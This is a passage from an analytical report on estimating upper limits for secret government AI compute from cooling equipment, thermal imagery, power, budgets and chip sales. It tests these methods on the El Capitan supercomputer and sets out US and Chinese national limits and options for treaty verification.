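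Koopmanschap and Barten expect off-grid power to look increasingly normal as more commercial data centers bring their own generators, so a private power plant will be a weaker clue to what it supplies. But a site still has to release its heat outdoors, wherever its electricity comes from.

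## What cooling equipment and heat reveal

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. At the efficiency of Building 3 in Omaha, 100,000 H100e draw 71 MW and give off about 71 MW of heat. If that heat stayed in the building, the chips would soon overheat and shut down, so the capacity of a site's cooling equipment limits how much computing it can sustain.

A site can store heat briefly, but not for a whole training run. Over 100 days, 71 MW of heat adds up to 6.1 × 10¹⁴ joules. Warming a cubic meter of water by 20 °C absorbs about 84 million joules, so storing all that heat would take 7.3 million cubic meters of water, or about 2,900 Olympic swimming pools.

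### How the heat leaves a building

In most large data centers, water or another coolant carries the heat from the servers to equipment outdoors. Many use chillers, which work like refrigerators, using a compressor and a refrigerant to cool the water that circulates through the building. An air-cooled chiller gets rid of the heat by blowing outside air over a hot coil. From above, it looks like a long box with a grid of small fans. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, each chiller has 24 fans.

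Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, hidden from satellites, but they pass their heat to cooling towers outside. A cooling tower runs warm water through a stream of air, and the water that evaporates carries heat away. Towers form rectangular blocks with a few very large fans on top. An air-cooled condenser can look similar from above, but it blows air across closed pipes to turn refrigerant vapor back into liquid. Because it evaporates no water, it generally removes less heat than a tower of the same size.

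According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, identifying a data center's main features requires images with a resolution of at least 50 cm per pixel, and seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires better than 30 cm. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-meter pixels, enough to follow construction but not to count fans. Sharp commercial images can cost several thousand dollars each.

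### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI often has little direct information about a site's power, so it relies on cooling equipment, senior researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

The team identifies the type of equipment, counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans' diameter and the floor space each unit takes up. It then estimates each unit's capacity with a regression, a formula fitted to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. Chillers and cooling towers have separate regressions. The last step is:

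IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment has to remove along with the computers' heat. It lies between 1 and the site's peak PUE. An upper limit should use 1, which assumes that all the heat comes from computers.

Epoch AI checked the regression against a permit for one of Google's buildings in Omaha. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model puts their total capacity at 210.5 MW, or 30 MW per tower. The permit gives the capacity as a flow of water, 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute make one cooling tower ton, which equals 4,396 watts:

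144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the agreement depends partly on the convention's assumption that water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) in the tower. Water that cools more carries away more heat, so if Google's water cooled by 15 °F, the same flow would carry away 318 MW.

The permit also confirms only the towers' cooling capacity, not the computers' power. Epoch AI estimates that each building at Omaha has about 79 MW of IT power, so these seven towers could remove 2.7 times the heat of one building's computers. Some towers may be spares, or the towers may serve more than one building. An analyst who knew only the cooling capacity would have to set the upper limit on the building's IT power at 210.5 MW or more.

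### How far off the estimate can be

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. Capacity also depends on the weather and on fan speed, which satellite images don't show. A simple air cooler removes heat roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the incoming fluid and the outside air. With fluid at 50 °C, the difference is 15 °C on a 35 °C day and 30 °C on a 20 °C day, so the same unit can remove twice as much heat on the milder day.

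Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases where it found a site's true cooling capacity. When it had to compare them with other figures, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. But Epoch AI tuned the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger. The factor of 1.4 that covers 80% of its IT power estimates allows for slightly more error than the 77% to 118% range.

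Only underestimates matter for an upper limit. If the model gives 77% of the true value, the true value is 1.3 times the estimate. The table applies each error to a site that the model estimates at 100 MW of IT power, or 141,000 H100e at Building 3's efficiency.

| Allowance for error | Multiplier | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest underestimate in the comparisons | 1.3 | 130 MW | 183,000 |
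| Epoch AI's 80% range | 1.4 | 140 MW | 197,000 |
| Full range of the specifications | 2 | 200 MW | 282,000 |

The middle row gives a limit with 90% confidence, under the same assumption as at Omaha. The bottom row gives a safer limit for a state that may run its equipment unusually hard.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The site's published capacity is 300 MW, so the top of the range is a valid upper bound but is 67% above the published figure.

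Converting megawatts to H100e adds uncertainty because the result depends on which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 170 MW of IT power. Epoch AI thinks it contains Huawei's own chips, which would amount to 81,000 H100e, or 2.1 kW per H100e. With chips as efficient as those in Building 3, the same power and cooling would support 239,000 H100e. An upper limit based only on cooling has to use the higher figure.

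### When the model fails

Epoch AI's largest published error with this method was at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. Analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned what the equipment was. Because the error made the estimate too high, it would not have invalidated an upper limit, but mistaking cooling towers for air-cooled equipment could make the limit far too low. When the equipment type is uncertain, the analyst should assume the one that removes the most heat and then check whether the building could plausibly hold that many computers.

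Amazon's standard buildings are a more serious problem because they have no obvious fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover them, and an analyst who counted visible fans would estimate that such a building has almost no computing capacity. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space, but a government with plenty of land could spread its chips out.

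Images taken during construction may help with buildings like these. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that before the roof goes on, the foundations can show how many rows of computer racks the owner plans to install. This works only if a satellite took a sharp picture at the right time. Even then, a later refit could put more power into the same rows.

### Finding sites that nobody has announced

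Analysts can count cooling fans only if they know which building to look at. Epoch AI usually gets a lead from the news or from permits. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked for recently cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Without such a lead, finding a secret site could mean searching a whole country.

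The best public evidence on how small a data center satellites can find comes from a program that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every test site above 10 MW and missed all four below that, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

The test had only four sites below 10 MW, and a program that could find half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection might start to fail anywhere in that range.

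Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites above 10 MW the test included, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. If the program found all of 10 sites, we could be 95% confident only that it finds at least 74% of such sites. If it found all of 30, that figure would rise to 90%. They also do not give a false-alarm rate. In a country with 100,000 large industrial buildings, a 1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms.

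The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic about using satellite images to find data centers. It considers the images better for monitoring known sites, because even very large data centers can look like ordinary industrial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten also explain why 10 MW might be a natural dividing line. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100e would need such equipment but could fit in about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have a cooling tower. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings.

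At 1 MW, a site would more likely use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kW, it would fit in a 12-meter shipping container and need only packaged air conditioning, which 43% of American commercial buildings have. The table shows whether Koopmanschap and Barten think a satellite search works at each size.

| Site size (H100e) | Approximate heat | No concealment | Active concealment |
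|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Works | Partly works |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Works | Fails |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Fails | Fails |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fails | Fails |

They conclude that they cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if a state is actively concealing them, though hiding 100,000 in one place would be difficult. They acknowledge that the 10,000 threshold relies on Clymer's work alone, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. There is even less evidence on concealment, because Clymer's test doesn't seem to have included any sites that someone was trying to hide. As with power lines, the thresholds in H100e will rise as chips become more efficient.

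### What thermal images add

Ordinary satellite images show what cooling equipment a site has, but not whether it is running. Infrared images can help because running equipment is usually warmer than its surroundings. Wasil and colleagues (2024) proposed that infrared imaging could help find concealed data centers, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining it with inspections of suspicious sites. Scher and Thiergart add that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly, whereas an office warms and cools with the sun and its working hours.

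Until recently, civilian thermal images were too coarse to isolate the heat from a 2,000-square-meter building. The American Landsat 8 satellite has a thermal resolution of 100 meters, so a building that size fills only a fifth of one pixel. If its roof were 10 °C warmer than the ground around it, the pixel would appear only about 2 °C warmer, and a dark parking lot could have the same effect. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. At that resolution, the same building would cover about 160 pixels, enough to separate the roof from the cooling equipment.

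SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-meter thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, one of the largest data centers in the United States. According to the company, heat from the chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu can take images by day and night and that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. Frequent images would let analysts check for the steady temperature that Scher and Thiergart describe, though smelters and other factories that run continuously may look much the same.

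Installed cooling equipment can overstate how much computing a site is doing. In March 2026, SynMax, a company that monitors construction by satellite, examined a 50 MW building in Vineland, New Jersey, five months after its reported startup date. The rooftop cooling was fully installed, but a thermal review found that the building was not operating. An analyst counting the cooling units would have estimated up to 50 MW of computing, when there was little or none.

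These images show activity, but estimating megawatts from them is much harder. A cooling tower sheds most of its heat by evaporation, so its surfaces can stay fairly cool under a heavy load. Public research is also at an early stage. The Federation of American Scientists and a university research poster, *Growing Satellite Data Applications for the Energy Sector* (Friedland and Holloway, 2025), both list thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future study.

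Even a reliable thermal measurement, like an electricity bill, would bound the amount of computing under way but not the number of chips, because the owner could have switched some off.

### Underground and underwater sites

Putting a data center underground hides its computers, but nearly all of their heat still has to leave through air shafts or in water, because rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb much of it. Suppose a cavern has 20,000 square meters of walls, floor and ceiling, all 30 °C warmer than the surrounding rock. After 100 days, a typical rock would be absorbing only about 0.3 MW, less than half a percent of the heat that 100,000 H100e produce at Building 3's efficiency.

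The air or water outlets can be some distance from the computers, and the fans may be inside a tunnel where nobody can count them. A military bunker's cooling equipment might be sheltered even if the bunker's location is known, because exposed equipment is easy to bomb. In either case, counting the visible fans no longer gives an upper bound on the computing inside. Thermal images might reveal a concentrated outlet, but the heat is harder to attribute if it emerges near a factory or power station that already releases a lot of heat.

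Other evidence can partly compensate. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten consider seismic sensors especially useful for buried sites because they can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans. But the sensors have to be close to the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. The owner could also dampen the vibrations.

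Releasing heat into deep or moving water weakens the evidence further, because the water can absorb and spread a lot of heat with little change in temperature. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine whether a state could secretly train a model with 100,000 H100e on the seabed. They estimate that the cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, that power and cooling would be manageable, and that the heat would be unlikely to show at the surface except in shallow, calm water.

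Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 km from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant had a capacity of about 5,900 MW and released its water at the surface. HotSat-2's sharper images may not help much at sea because its sensor lacks the two infrared channels scientists use to measure absolute water temperature.

Maintenance would be a bigger problem than heat for the operator of an underwater site. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Fixing such faults often requires someone to handle the equipment. Teague and colleagues think observers would be more likely to notice an underwater site's construction and maintenance than its heat, since only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables. They consider underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings easier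 ways to evade a treaty.

### Is spare cooling safe for an upper limit?

Owners usually install more cooling than they need so the site can keep running through a heat wave or a breakdown. If one of seven identical cooling towers is a spare, counting all seven overstates the cooling requirement by 17%. Some of the capacity may also serve offices or ordinary processors. An upper limit on AI compute based on cooling capacity is therefore still valid, but looser.

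Spare capacity becomes a risk if the analyst subtracts it. A government in a hurry could run every unit at once and accept that a breakdown would interrupt the work. It could also schedule a 100-day training run for the winter, when some kinds of cooling equipment can remove much more heat than their hot-weather rating suggests. A safe limit counts every unit and allows for the most heat each could remove in the coldest season:

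IT power ≤ highest plausible capacity per unit × number of units + cooling that is out of sight

The last term decides whether the result is a true ceiling. An analyst can set it near zero if all of a building's equipment is in the open and satellites recorded its construction from start to finish. For a site with tunnels, a river intake or a design like Amazon's, counting fans doesn't limit that term, so the analyst has to rely on the power supply instead.

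## Combining the limits, and testing them on a known site

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, does classified work on nuclear weapons, but the US government has published its chip count, cost and power draw. An analyst can therefore treat the machine as if it were secret, apply each method, and compare the results with the published figures.

### The official figures

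Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *El Capitan* lists 46,080 of AMD's MI300A chips, four in each of 11,520 servers. The laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists the same number of servers but only 44,544 chips. *Highlights* (2026), from TOP500, the group that ranks the fastest supercomputers, reports that El Capitan ran its benchmark on 11,340,000 cores. According to AMD, an MI300A has 24 processor cores and 228 graphics compute units. If TOP500 counts both, the benchmark used exactly 45,000 chips, which is more than 44,544, so the lower count is probably out of date. At 1.961 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, each chip equals 0.99 H100e, and the machine's 46,080 chips equal about 45,700 H100e.

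TOP500 lists the machine's power as 29.7 MW during the benchmark, and Lockwood's *El Capitan* puts the peak at 34.8 MW. The $600 million cost comes from the Department of Energy's 2019 announcement, *DOE's NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer*.

The site can support much more than this one machine. In 2022 the lab finished a $100 million upgrade that raised the computing center's electrical capacity from 45 MW to 85 MW and its cooling capacity from 10,000 to 28,000 tons, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA Administrator Hruby dedicates LLNL's new Emergency Operations Center*. The work included a 115 kV transmission line, transformers and cooling towers.

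A ton of cooling can mean 3,517 watts (the ordinary refrigeration ton) or 4,396 watts (the cooling tower ton). The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Completes Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Exascale Computing Facility Modernization Project* (2022) describes the cooling capacity as enough to melt 28,000 tons of ice in a day. That description matches the refrigeration ton, so the capacity is 98 MW. An outsider who read only "28,000 tons" would have to allow for 123 MW, the figure if these were cooling tower tons.

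### Treating El Capitan as secret

The table converts each piece of evidence to H100e using 0.71 kW per H100e, the efficiency of Building 3 at Google's Omaha site, and $26 million per megawatt for servers and networking. The true figure is 45,700 H100e.

| Evidence | Power | Limit (H100e) | Limit ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips outside China with no named owner | – | 3,360,000 | 74 |
| Cooling, in cooling tower tons | 123 MW | 173,000 | 3.8 |
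| One 115 kV line rated for 600 amps | 120 MW | 169,000 | 3.7 |
| Cooling, in refrigeration tons | 98 MW | 139,000 | 3.0 |
| Site's electrical capacity | 85 MW | 120,000 | 2.6 |
| Machine's peak power | 34.8 MW | 49,000 | 1.07 |
| Machine's power during the benchmark | 29.7 MW | 41,800 | 0.91 |
| Contract price of $600 million | 23 MW | 32,500 | 0.71 |

The last two limits are false, though they are based on the most precise evidence in the table: a published power reading and the actual contract price.

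The site limits hold, and they are loose mainly because the lab planned ahead. It meant the 85 MW to power two exascale machines, so that it could install El Capitan's successor before switching El Capitan off, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Lawrence Livermore plans two exascale supercomputers totaling 85MW*. Livermore also runs other machines, including two smaller unclassified systems, Tuolumne and RZAdams, which have another 5,120 MI300A chips between them, based on the core counts in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Livermore Computing Systems Summary*. These chips bring the lab's total to about 51,000 H100e, still well under half of the electrical limit.

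Floor space would have been a poor guide. When the lab commissioned the main computing building, the building had 12 MW of power for 48,000 square feet of machine room. The upgrade gave the same room seven times as much power.

### Why the precise evidence failed

The contract price gave a false limit because the government paid less than commercial buyers do. At $600 million, El Capitan cost about $13,100 per H100e, compared with the $18,500 implied by Epoch AI's cost per megawatt and Building 3's efficiency. That is a 29% discount, and the real one may be larger, because GeekWire quotes a filing by the manufacturer, Cray, that puts the build contract at about $523 million, including maintenance and other services. Allowing for a 30% discount would have raised the limit to 46,400 H100e, barely above the true figure. Cray agreed to the price in 2019, years before the boom in AI chips, so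 a government buying today might not get such a discount, but a limit still has to allow for one.

The power reading failed because El Capitan is more efficient than Building 3, even though El Capitan's chips arrived two years before that building opened. The benchmark run drew 0.67 kW per H100e. An analyst using commercial rates in late 2024 would have been much further off. Building 2 at Omaha opened that November at 1.65 kW per H100e because Google was filling it with the chips it had rather than the most efficient ones on the market. At that rate, 29.7 MW supports only 18,000 H100e, about 40% of the actual figure.

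Knowing the exact chip would not have fixed this. AMD rates the MI300A at 550 watts, or 957 watts with Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.74. Dividing El Capitan's 34.8 MW peak by that figure gives 36,400 chips, about 10,000 fewer than the machine has. The MI300A has ordinary processor cores built in, so its servers need less equipment around each accelerator than the factor allows for.

Outdated records can also mislead. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Applying and Supporting State-of-the-Art Computing* still lists 30 MW of machine power and 7,200 tons of cooling for the main building. Those figures would have produced limits of 42,300 H100e from power and at most 44,600 from cooling, both too low. The error would have come from a web page the lab hadn't updated, not from an attempt to deceive.

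Estimates based on cooling water flow can also be far too low. El Capitan circulates 5 to 9 million gallons a day, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *El Capitan Fun Facts*. Under the cooling tower convention of 3 gallons per minute per ton, that flow would correspond to 5 to 9 MW of heat, but the machine gives off about 30 MW. The convention assumes that the water warms by 5.6 °C, but it would have to warm by roughly 18 to 33 °C to carry that much heat.

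### What sales records would have shown

The worldwide residual is a valid upper limit on El Capitan's capacity, but it is 74 times too high. Chip designers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, based on figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by company. El Capitan's total capacity equals about one day of those shipments.

An analyst who knew that the secret machine used AMD chips could set a much tighter limit. AMD's AI chip revenue for 2024 was a little over $5 billion. By Omdia's estimates, buyers other than Meta, Microsoft and Oracle accounted for slightly under 10% of its MI300X sales. If the same share applied to all of AMD's AI chips, those other buyers spent about $500 million. At commercial prices of $10,000 to $15,000, that would buy 33,000 to 50,000 chips. The top of that range is only just above El Capitan's 46,080 chips, which leaves almost none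 for anyone else. At the government's price of around $6,000, the same money would buy about 83,000 chips, so here too, using a commercial price could have produced a false limit.

Sales records also would not have shown when the machine became classified. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) records that the chips arrived between March and May 2024, that the first users worked on an unclassified network, and that the lab moved the machine to its classified environment in March 2025. That move required no purchase, construction or change in power supply. An outside analyst should therefore count unclassified government machines as capacity that could become classified at short notice.

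### What one site can and cannot show

El Capitan alone is enough to show that an upper limit cannot safely assume commercial prices or average commercial efficiency. The national calculations below include corrections for both.

A single success proves much less, because a method that gives a false limit a fifth of the time would still pass one test 80% of the time. To be 95% confident that a method fails no more than 5% of the time, analysts would need to test it at 59 representative sites without a failure, and nobody has that many. Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, is an obvious second site, since The Next Platform reports that it added 5,200 tons of cooling for its supercomputers, or 18 to 23 MW.

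El Capitan was also an easy test case because the lab publishes its site capacity, the cooling towers were not hidden, and the analyst already knows the address. Its funding came through the Department of Energy, so a limit based on US intelligence budgets would not have covered the machine. The test doesn't show how the methods perform against a government that buries its cooling equipment or buys chips through a front company.

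### Taking the lowest limit

When several limits apply to the same stock of chips, the lowest one is the tightest:

U = min(chips, budget, power)

Combining methods also helps because each misses different things. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer in Shenzhen, has led the TOP500 ranking since June 2026 using only domestically designed central processors (Ma, 2026, *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*). A count of accelerators would miss it completely. On a test of the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses, LineShine reached a little under half of El Capitan's speed, so it might be worth very roughly 20,000 H100e. Its 42 MW of power would give a loose but probably correct upper limit of about 59,000 H100e.

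But the minimum is a true ceiling only if every limit that went into it is true. In the El Capitan table, the lowest limit is 32,500, from the contract price, and it is too low. If the analyst had used only the residual and the site's power and cooling, the minimum would have been 120,000, which is a true ceiling.

Choosing the lowest of several uncertain figures tends to select one that is too low. In a mild example, Epoch AI had six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which put the power of each building at between 139 and 190 MW. Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy figure. The lowest figure, 139 MW, is 5% below that, so it would not work as a ceiling.

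### How much confidence is left

Suppose each of three methods gives a true ceiling 95% of the time. In the worst case, their failures never coincide, so at least one method fails 15% of the time and all three limits hold together only 85% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three hold 0.95³, or 85.7%, of the time.

For k limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each one needs a confidence of:

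1 − 0.05 ÷ k

The last column of the table shows how much a limit based on cooling equipment must be loosened to allow for estimation error. The calculation uses Epoch AI's finding that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4, and assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Number of limits | Joint confidence if each has 95% | Confidence each needs for a joint 95% | Multiplier on a cooling estimate |
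|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 1.54 |
| 2 | 90% | 97.5% | 1.67 |
| 3 | 85% | 98.3% | 1.75 |
| 4 | 80% | 98.75% | 1.80 |

Going from one limit to three therefore loosens the cooling limit by about 14%. This is a small loss if the other two limits are at all useful.

An analyst can also divide the 5% chance of failure unequally among the limits. If the budget limit will be enormous anyway, raising its confidence to 99.5% makes it higher still but doesn't change the combined limit. Doing the same for power leaves a 4% chance of failure for the chip count. If one limit is always far below the others, the analyst can drop the others and use that one at 95% confidence.

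A single simulation avoids most of this. Epoch AI (2026) reports the 5th and 95th percentiles of its simulated results, so the top of its 90% interval is already a 95% upper limit. An analyst could simulate all three methods together, record the lowest of the three ceilings in each run, and take the 95th percentile of those. The result has 95% confidence without any adjustment, provided the input ranges are right. Epoch AI says some guesswork goes into its ranges. The simulation also can't account for sources of error left out of it, such as an unnoticed gas turbine.

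### Limits on countries and limits on sites

The minimum rule works only if every limit applies to the same thing. Chip sales and budgets can limit a whole country, while power and cooling limit the site where an analyst measured them. At Livermore, the minimum of 3.36 million and 120,000 is 120,000, but this does not limit compute in the rest of the United States.

A national limit based on power has two parts:

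National limit = sum of the limits for known sites + number of unfound sites × the most that an unfound site could hold

The second part is the problem, because satellite searches seem to become unreliable below about 10 MW. A site of that size can hold about 14,000 H100e at Building 3's efficiency, so 71 such sites would hold a million. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW, most of them well below 10 MW. A government could add dozens of small sites without making the total look unusual.

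Site power can tighten a national limit only if the analyst has a list of sites that is complete down to some known size. If the analyst instead caps the number of undiscovered sites based on how many the government could afford, the power limit depends on the budget limit and cannot be much tighter than it.

### Two national calculations

The figures below for the United States and China are new calculations based on published inputs and stated assumptions. They cover AI chips that each government could have held in secret at the end of 2025, excluding chips in classified cloud regions, which an analyst would have to add.

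The low, middle and high columns represent different sets of assumptions, not confidence levels. The low column uses the most restrictive assumptions someone might argue for, and the high column uses those a cautious analyst would need for a ceiling.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per H100e, United States | 1.65 kW | 0.71 kW | 0.67 kW |
| Power per H100e, China | 2.1 kW | 0.71 kW | 0.67 kW |
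| Cost | $38 million per MW | $26 million per MW | $13,100 per H100e |
| US spending on AI hardware | 5% of $397 billion | 10% of $397 billion | $397 billion |
| Chinese spending on AI hardware | 2% of $984 billion | 5% of $1,560 billion | $2,844 billion |
| Secret sites on the analyst's list, 85 MW each | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Unfound sites, 10 MW each | 20 | 100 | 500 |

The low efficiency figure comes from Building 2 for the United States and from Huawei's Horinger data center for China. The high column uses El Capitan's efficiency and price. US spending is the sum of the topline intelligence budgets for 2022 to 2025. Chinese spending is four years at a constant annual rate, which is either the official defense budget of $246 billion, the $390 billion midpoint of the Pentagon's estimate, or Eaglen's figure of $711 billion. The calculation assumes that all the power goes to computing equipment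 (a PUE of 1). The numbers of sites are pure assumptions, because there is no public list of either country's secret computing sites. The numbers are the same for both countries because there was no reason to treat them differently.

### The United States

The low value for the chip count is the 1 million H100e that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain after further tracing. The middle value is 1.7 million, which is the 2.4 million left outside China after subtracting Tesla and the smaller neoclouds, minus the 660,000 that smugglers moved to China.

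The high value subtracts nothing. It adds 2 million to cover statistical error, assuming that the total and the attributed chips each have a 10% standard error and that the two errors have a correlation of 0.8. It also adds 2.2 million for chips from designers that Epoch AI doesn't count, including any that an agency commissioned for itself. The result is 7.6 million.

| Method (millions of H100e) | Low | Middle | High |
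|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.0 | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Budget | 0.32 | 2.1 | 30 |
| Power | 0.38 | 2.6 | 10 |
| Lowest | 0.32 (budget) | 1.7 (chips) | 7.6 (chips) |

The high limit is 24 times the low one. The chip count sets the limit in the middle and high columns, and the budget sets it only if the analyst assumes that AI hardware took 5% of intelligence spending.

For the United States, the chips with unnamed owners contribute most to the width of the range. Tracing those owners well enough to replace the high chip count with the middle one would, on its own, cut the ratio from 24 to 5.5. Changing only the low column's power figure, from 1.65 kW per H100e to 0.71, would cut it to 10. Settling only the budget share, at 10%, would cut it to 20, because the power limit would then bind in the low column.

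The high budget value of 30 million H100e exceeds the world's stock, even though it leaves out the Pentagon's other classified programs and the Department of Energy. Three-quarters of the high power value comes from the assumption that 500 sites remain unfound. If we assumed 300 instead, power would replace the chip count as the lowest limit, at 7.0 million H100e, and the answer would depend on an arbitrary guess.

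### China

The Chinese chip count covers every accelerator in the country. The central estimate is 1.8 million H100e. Adding the low ends of each source's range gives a low value of 1.2 million, and adding the high ends gives a high value of 3.8 million. The high value includes 2.3 million smuggled chips, estimated with Epoch AI's resale model.

| Method (millions of H100e) | Low | Middle | High |
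|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Budget | 0.25 | 4.2 | 220 |
| Power | 0.30 | 2.6 | 10 |
| Lowest | 0.25 (budget) | 1.8 (chips) | 3.8 (chips) |

China's high limit is 15 times its low limit, a smaller ratio than for the United States. Its high limit is also half the American one, mainly because export controls and limited domestic production keep the country's total stock of AI compute small. An analyst can use that total as an upper limit on the Chinese government's compute without knowing who owns the chips. This approach doesn't work for the American government because about 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

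Chip efficiency contributes most to the width of China's range. The low column assumes that the state runs only Huawei hardware at 2.1 kW per H100e. If it could also get chips as efficient as Building 3's, legally or not, the low limit would triple and the ratio would fall to 5. Smuggling is the second-largest contributor, and replacing 2.3 million smuggled H100e with the central estimate of 660,000 would lower the ratio to 9.

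The budget limit is useless in the high column, where it is more than ten times the world's stock of accelerators. Even in the middle column it is more than twice the number in China, because China has been short of chips rather than money.

The chip count leaves out chips that Chinese companies own or rent abroad, and machines like LineShine that contain no accelerators. One LineShine would add less than 1% to the high limit, so the government would need dozens of them, each drawing 42 MW, to raise that limit substantially.

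### Errors that the limits share

In the low column for the United States, the budget gives 320,000 H100e and power gives 380,000. Although the two methods start from different evidence, their agreement within 20% doesn't confirm the estimates, because both convert megawatts to H100e at 1.65 kW each. At 0.71 kW, they would agree just as well, at 740,000 and 880,000. The agreement comes from the assumed megawatts and doesn't test the conversion.

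Prices cause a similar problem for the chip and budget limits. If Nvidia's average price were $25,000 instead of $30,000, the same revenue would mean 20% more chips sold, and the same secret budget would also buy 20% more. An analyst who assumed $30,000 for both calculations would then set both limits too low.

If a shared error makes three 95% limits always fail together, the lowest limit still holds 95% of the time instead of 85%, but the second and third methods add no protection against that error. The safest approach is to vary the shared input, using the same value in every method each time, and report how far the lowest limit moves.

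Whether errors are independent also matters when adding up sites. If the errors at 20 sites are independent, they mostly cancel, so adding the 20 upper limits gives too high a limit for the total. If all 20 estimates rely on the same chip-efficiency figure, the errors don't cancel, and the sum is the right limit. Adding the upper limits is the cautious choice.

### Compared with a leading AI developer

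OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* derives that figure from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity, so it also depends on an assumed mix of chips. By the calculations above, the limit for secret US government compute ranges from about a fifth of OpenAI's capacity to 4.4 times that capacity, and the limit for China ranges from about a seventh to 2.2 times.

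Some of this uncertainty would remain even if the compute weren't classified. Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind's capacity between 1 million and 2.5 million H100e, a ratio of 2.5, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses. A ratio of 15 or 24 is much larger, but an analyst using public sources should not expect a ratio near 1.

Under the high or middle values, neither country's limit rules out a secret program as large as the leading commercial developer. The middle values almost exactly match OpenAI's size. Only the low values would rule out a program that large, and El Capitan has already shown that the efficiency used for the American low value is unsafe to assume.

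According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion. A secret American program that spent as much would take about 35% of the 2026 intelligence budget. The agencies probably could not shift that much money without Congress and many contractors noticing. The Pentagon's $46 billion request for sovereign AI infrastructure, however, would cover a year of spending at that rate.

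## What a treaty verifier could add

Much of the uncertainty in the public limits is about facts that somebody already knows. Nvidia has its shipping records, utilities have their meter readings, and each government knows where its own data centers are. A treaty verifier could ask for this information and send inspectors to check it.

| Quantity | Outside analyst's evidence | Verifier's evidence | What could still go wrong |
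|---|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | Revenue divided by an assumed price | Factory output and shipping records | A factory outside the agreement |
| Owners | Estimated market shares | Invoices, resale records and a register | Old resales and smuggling |
| Site power | Satellite images and permits | Meter readings and wiring plans | Generators behind the meter |
| Chips at a site | Power divided by an assumed efficiency | A physical count | Undeclared or closed sites |

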